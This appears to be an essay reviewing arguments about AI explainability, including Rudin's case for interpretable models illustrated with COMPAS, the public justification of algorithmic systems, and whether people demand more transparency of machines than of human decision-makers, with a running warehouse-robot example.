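*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) objects that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to final outcomes, because people and organisations have to act on its outputs. If they can't oversee the system properly, a more accurate system can lead to worse results overall. The paper recommends against uses in which AI largely replaces the decision-maker and people only check its outputs. It would allow opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as people can still explain the decision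 itself.

Test results for reliability also apply only under the conditions of the tests. Suppose the warehouse robots had injured one worker per million hours of use, compared with three for forklift trucks. This would be a good reason to buy robots limited to 1.2 metres per second, but the figure would not have applied after the manager raised the limit. The injured worker also could not learn from an average, even a valid one, whether her own accident was avoidable.

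### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong.

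The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this has to be so, particularly for data made up of meaningful facts such as a person's age and number of convictions. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US bail and parole decisions, which takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with a model that has three rules and predicts an arrest within two years if a person is:

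- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences
- of any age, with more than three previous offences

It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. A computer found the three rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

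If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each of the 130 answers on a form has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's other evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. But when the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple.

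The COMPAS comparison is weak evidence about complex learned models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and as Rudin acknowledges, it would probably be readable if its owner did not keep it secret. However, Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods did no better than readable ones at this task. New arrests may be hard to predict. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, cites a finding that COMPAS was not significantly more accurate than people with no training. If the data contain only a weak pattern, a few rules may capture most of it, but they might not capture most of the pattern in medical scans.

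Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate readable methods were. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter form of the proposal, in which anyone who wants to use a black box must first prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. According to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. This is plausible because proving that no such model exists is very difficult. The reporting rule would be easier to comply with and would still show how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing the readable model.

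Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, agree with Rudin that explaining a black box afterwards is "fool's gold". But they think readable models may well be less accurate, and want people to face that trade-off openly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues instead that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

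The warehouse robot is a harder case for Rudin than COMPAS because it works from camera images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, though some readability may still be possible without losing accuracy. The manufacturer could also add a distance sensor and a rule that stops the robot for anything within two metres. Anyone could read that rule, and it would have protected the worker even at 1.6 metres per second. It would also stop the robot for every misplaced box. Reading the model can't settle whether the protection is worth the delay, because that depends on priorities.

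### Justifying the rules

The first of the three rules that predict arrest is easy to understand, but a 19-year-old man could still object to being kept in jail because of his age and sex. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish models that people cannot fully grasp from models whose rules they can't see the reason for. They argue that making models understandable will not, by itself, resolve legal and policy concerns.

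Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that governments owe the public a justification of the whole system. One example is a US policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Publishing the phrases the software looks for would help explain why it selected particular students, but it would not show whether the government ought to revoke visas on such grounds. Pamuk wants information that ordinary people can understand, that deals with values as well as mechanisms, and that shows how a system distributes benefits and burdens. People could then judge the system by standards they had set through politics.

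Pamuk is also wary of explanations of how to get a different result. Some US authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If parents learned from such a system that they had to move house or get mental health treatment to keep their child, they would have little choice but to comply. The explanation would give them a way to change the outcome, but it would also give the state power over their private lives, and they could not question whether the demand made sense.

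Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that an explanation in administrative law is meant to justify a decision and the process behind it, not to explain the official who made it. An official's private motives may be impossible to discover, so the quality of the institution's reasons matters instead.

But a good justification of the rules does not show that the software followed them. If the State Department's software confused a student's account with someone else's, the student would need to know what happened in that case. It is also less clear who could demand a justification from a private company, since Pamuk's argument is about what governments owe to citizens. The workers who share the aisles with the robots would probably have the strongest claim.

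Walmsley suggests that people should at least be able to contest a system's outputs when its inner workings remain opaque. This works best when they can show independently that an output is wrong. The worker could prove that she was in the aisle, but a prisoner rated likely to reoffend can't prove the rating wrong while still in prison.

### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

If a forklift driver had hit the worker, nobody would have asked for an account of the driver's brain activity. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that demands for explainable AI often set a higher standard than people could meet. Judges and loan officers give reasons, but they do not reveal the mental processes that led to their decisions. The choice blindness experiments also show that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons.

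Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation and disagree only about what form it should take. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways to explain behaviour. From the "design stance", someone explains what a thing does by how it is built. From the "intentional stance", they explain it as the action of a rational agent with beliefs and aims. People usually justify their own actions by referring to their beliefs and aims, so Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should generally take the same form.

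Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. The intentional stance describes the system accurately as having "believed" that the nose was too high, but omits its heavy reliance on one sensor, which engineers needed to change. Saying that the robot "believed the aisle was clear" would help the warehouse just as little. They also argue that because people can redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, people are more responsible for what the algorithm does, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard by default.

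Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, their hidden processes differ. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and the designer's goals. AI systems can therefore go wrong in ways that nobody expects. Warehouses already use mirrors, horns and speed limits because forklift drivers overlook people in familiar ways, but a robot might overlook someone because of the pattern on a jacket. Hill gives a good reason to examine machines more closely, but the best way to do so might be more varied testing rather than an explanation of each decision.

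Other critics point out that people who give a reason can be held to it. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will face criticism for later hiring someone with less, and so has a motive to act consistently. Some evidence suggests that giving reasons changes later behaviour. In a follow-up to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had unknowingly defended the face they had rejected tended to pick that face when they chose again. In a similar experiment with political opinions, the false answers people had defended still influenced their views a week later. A program that explains a separate model's decisions has no such effect on the model.

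This difference is real, but it helps with future decisions more than past ones. The people in these experiments gave false reasons and later acted more consistently with them. An applicant who wants to know whether the recruiter discriminated learns nothing from the recruiter's later consistency.

A company can also make a binding commitment, even if its model can't. If the warehouse tells its workers that the robots stop for anyone within two metres, the workers can hold the company to that promise, and engineers can test every robot against it. A forklift driver can answer questions that no log covers, such as whether a manager told them to hurry. For a robot, those questions should go to the manager who raised the speed limit.
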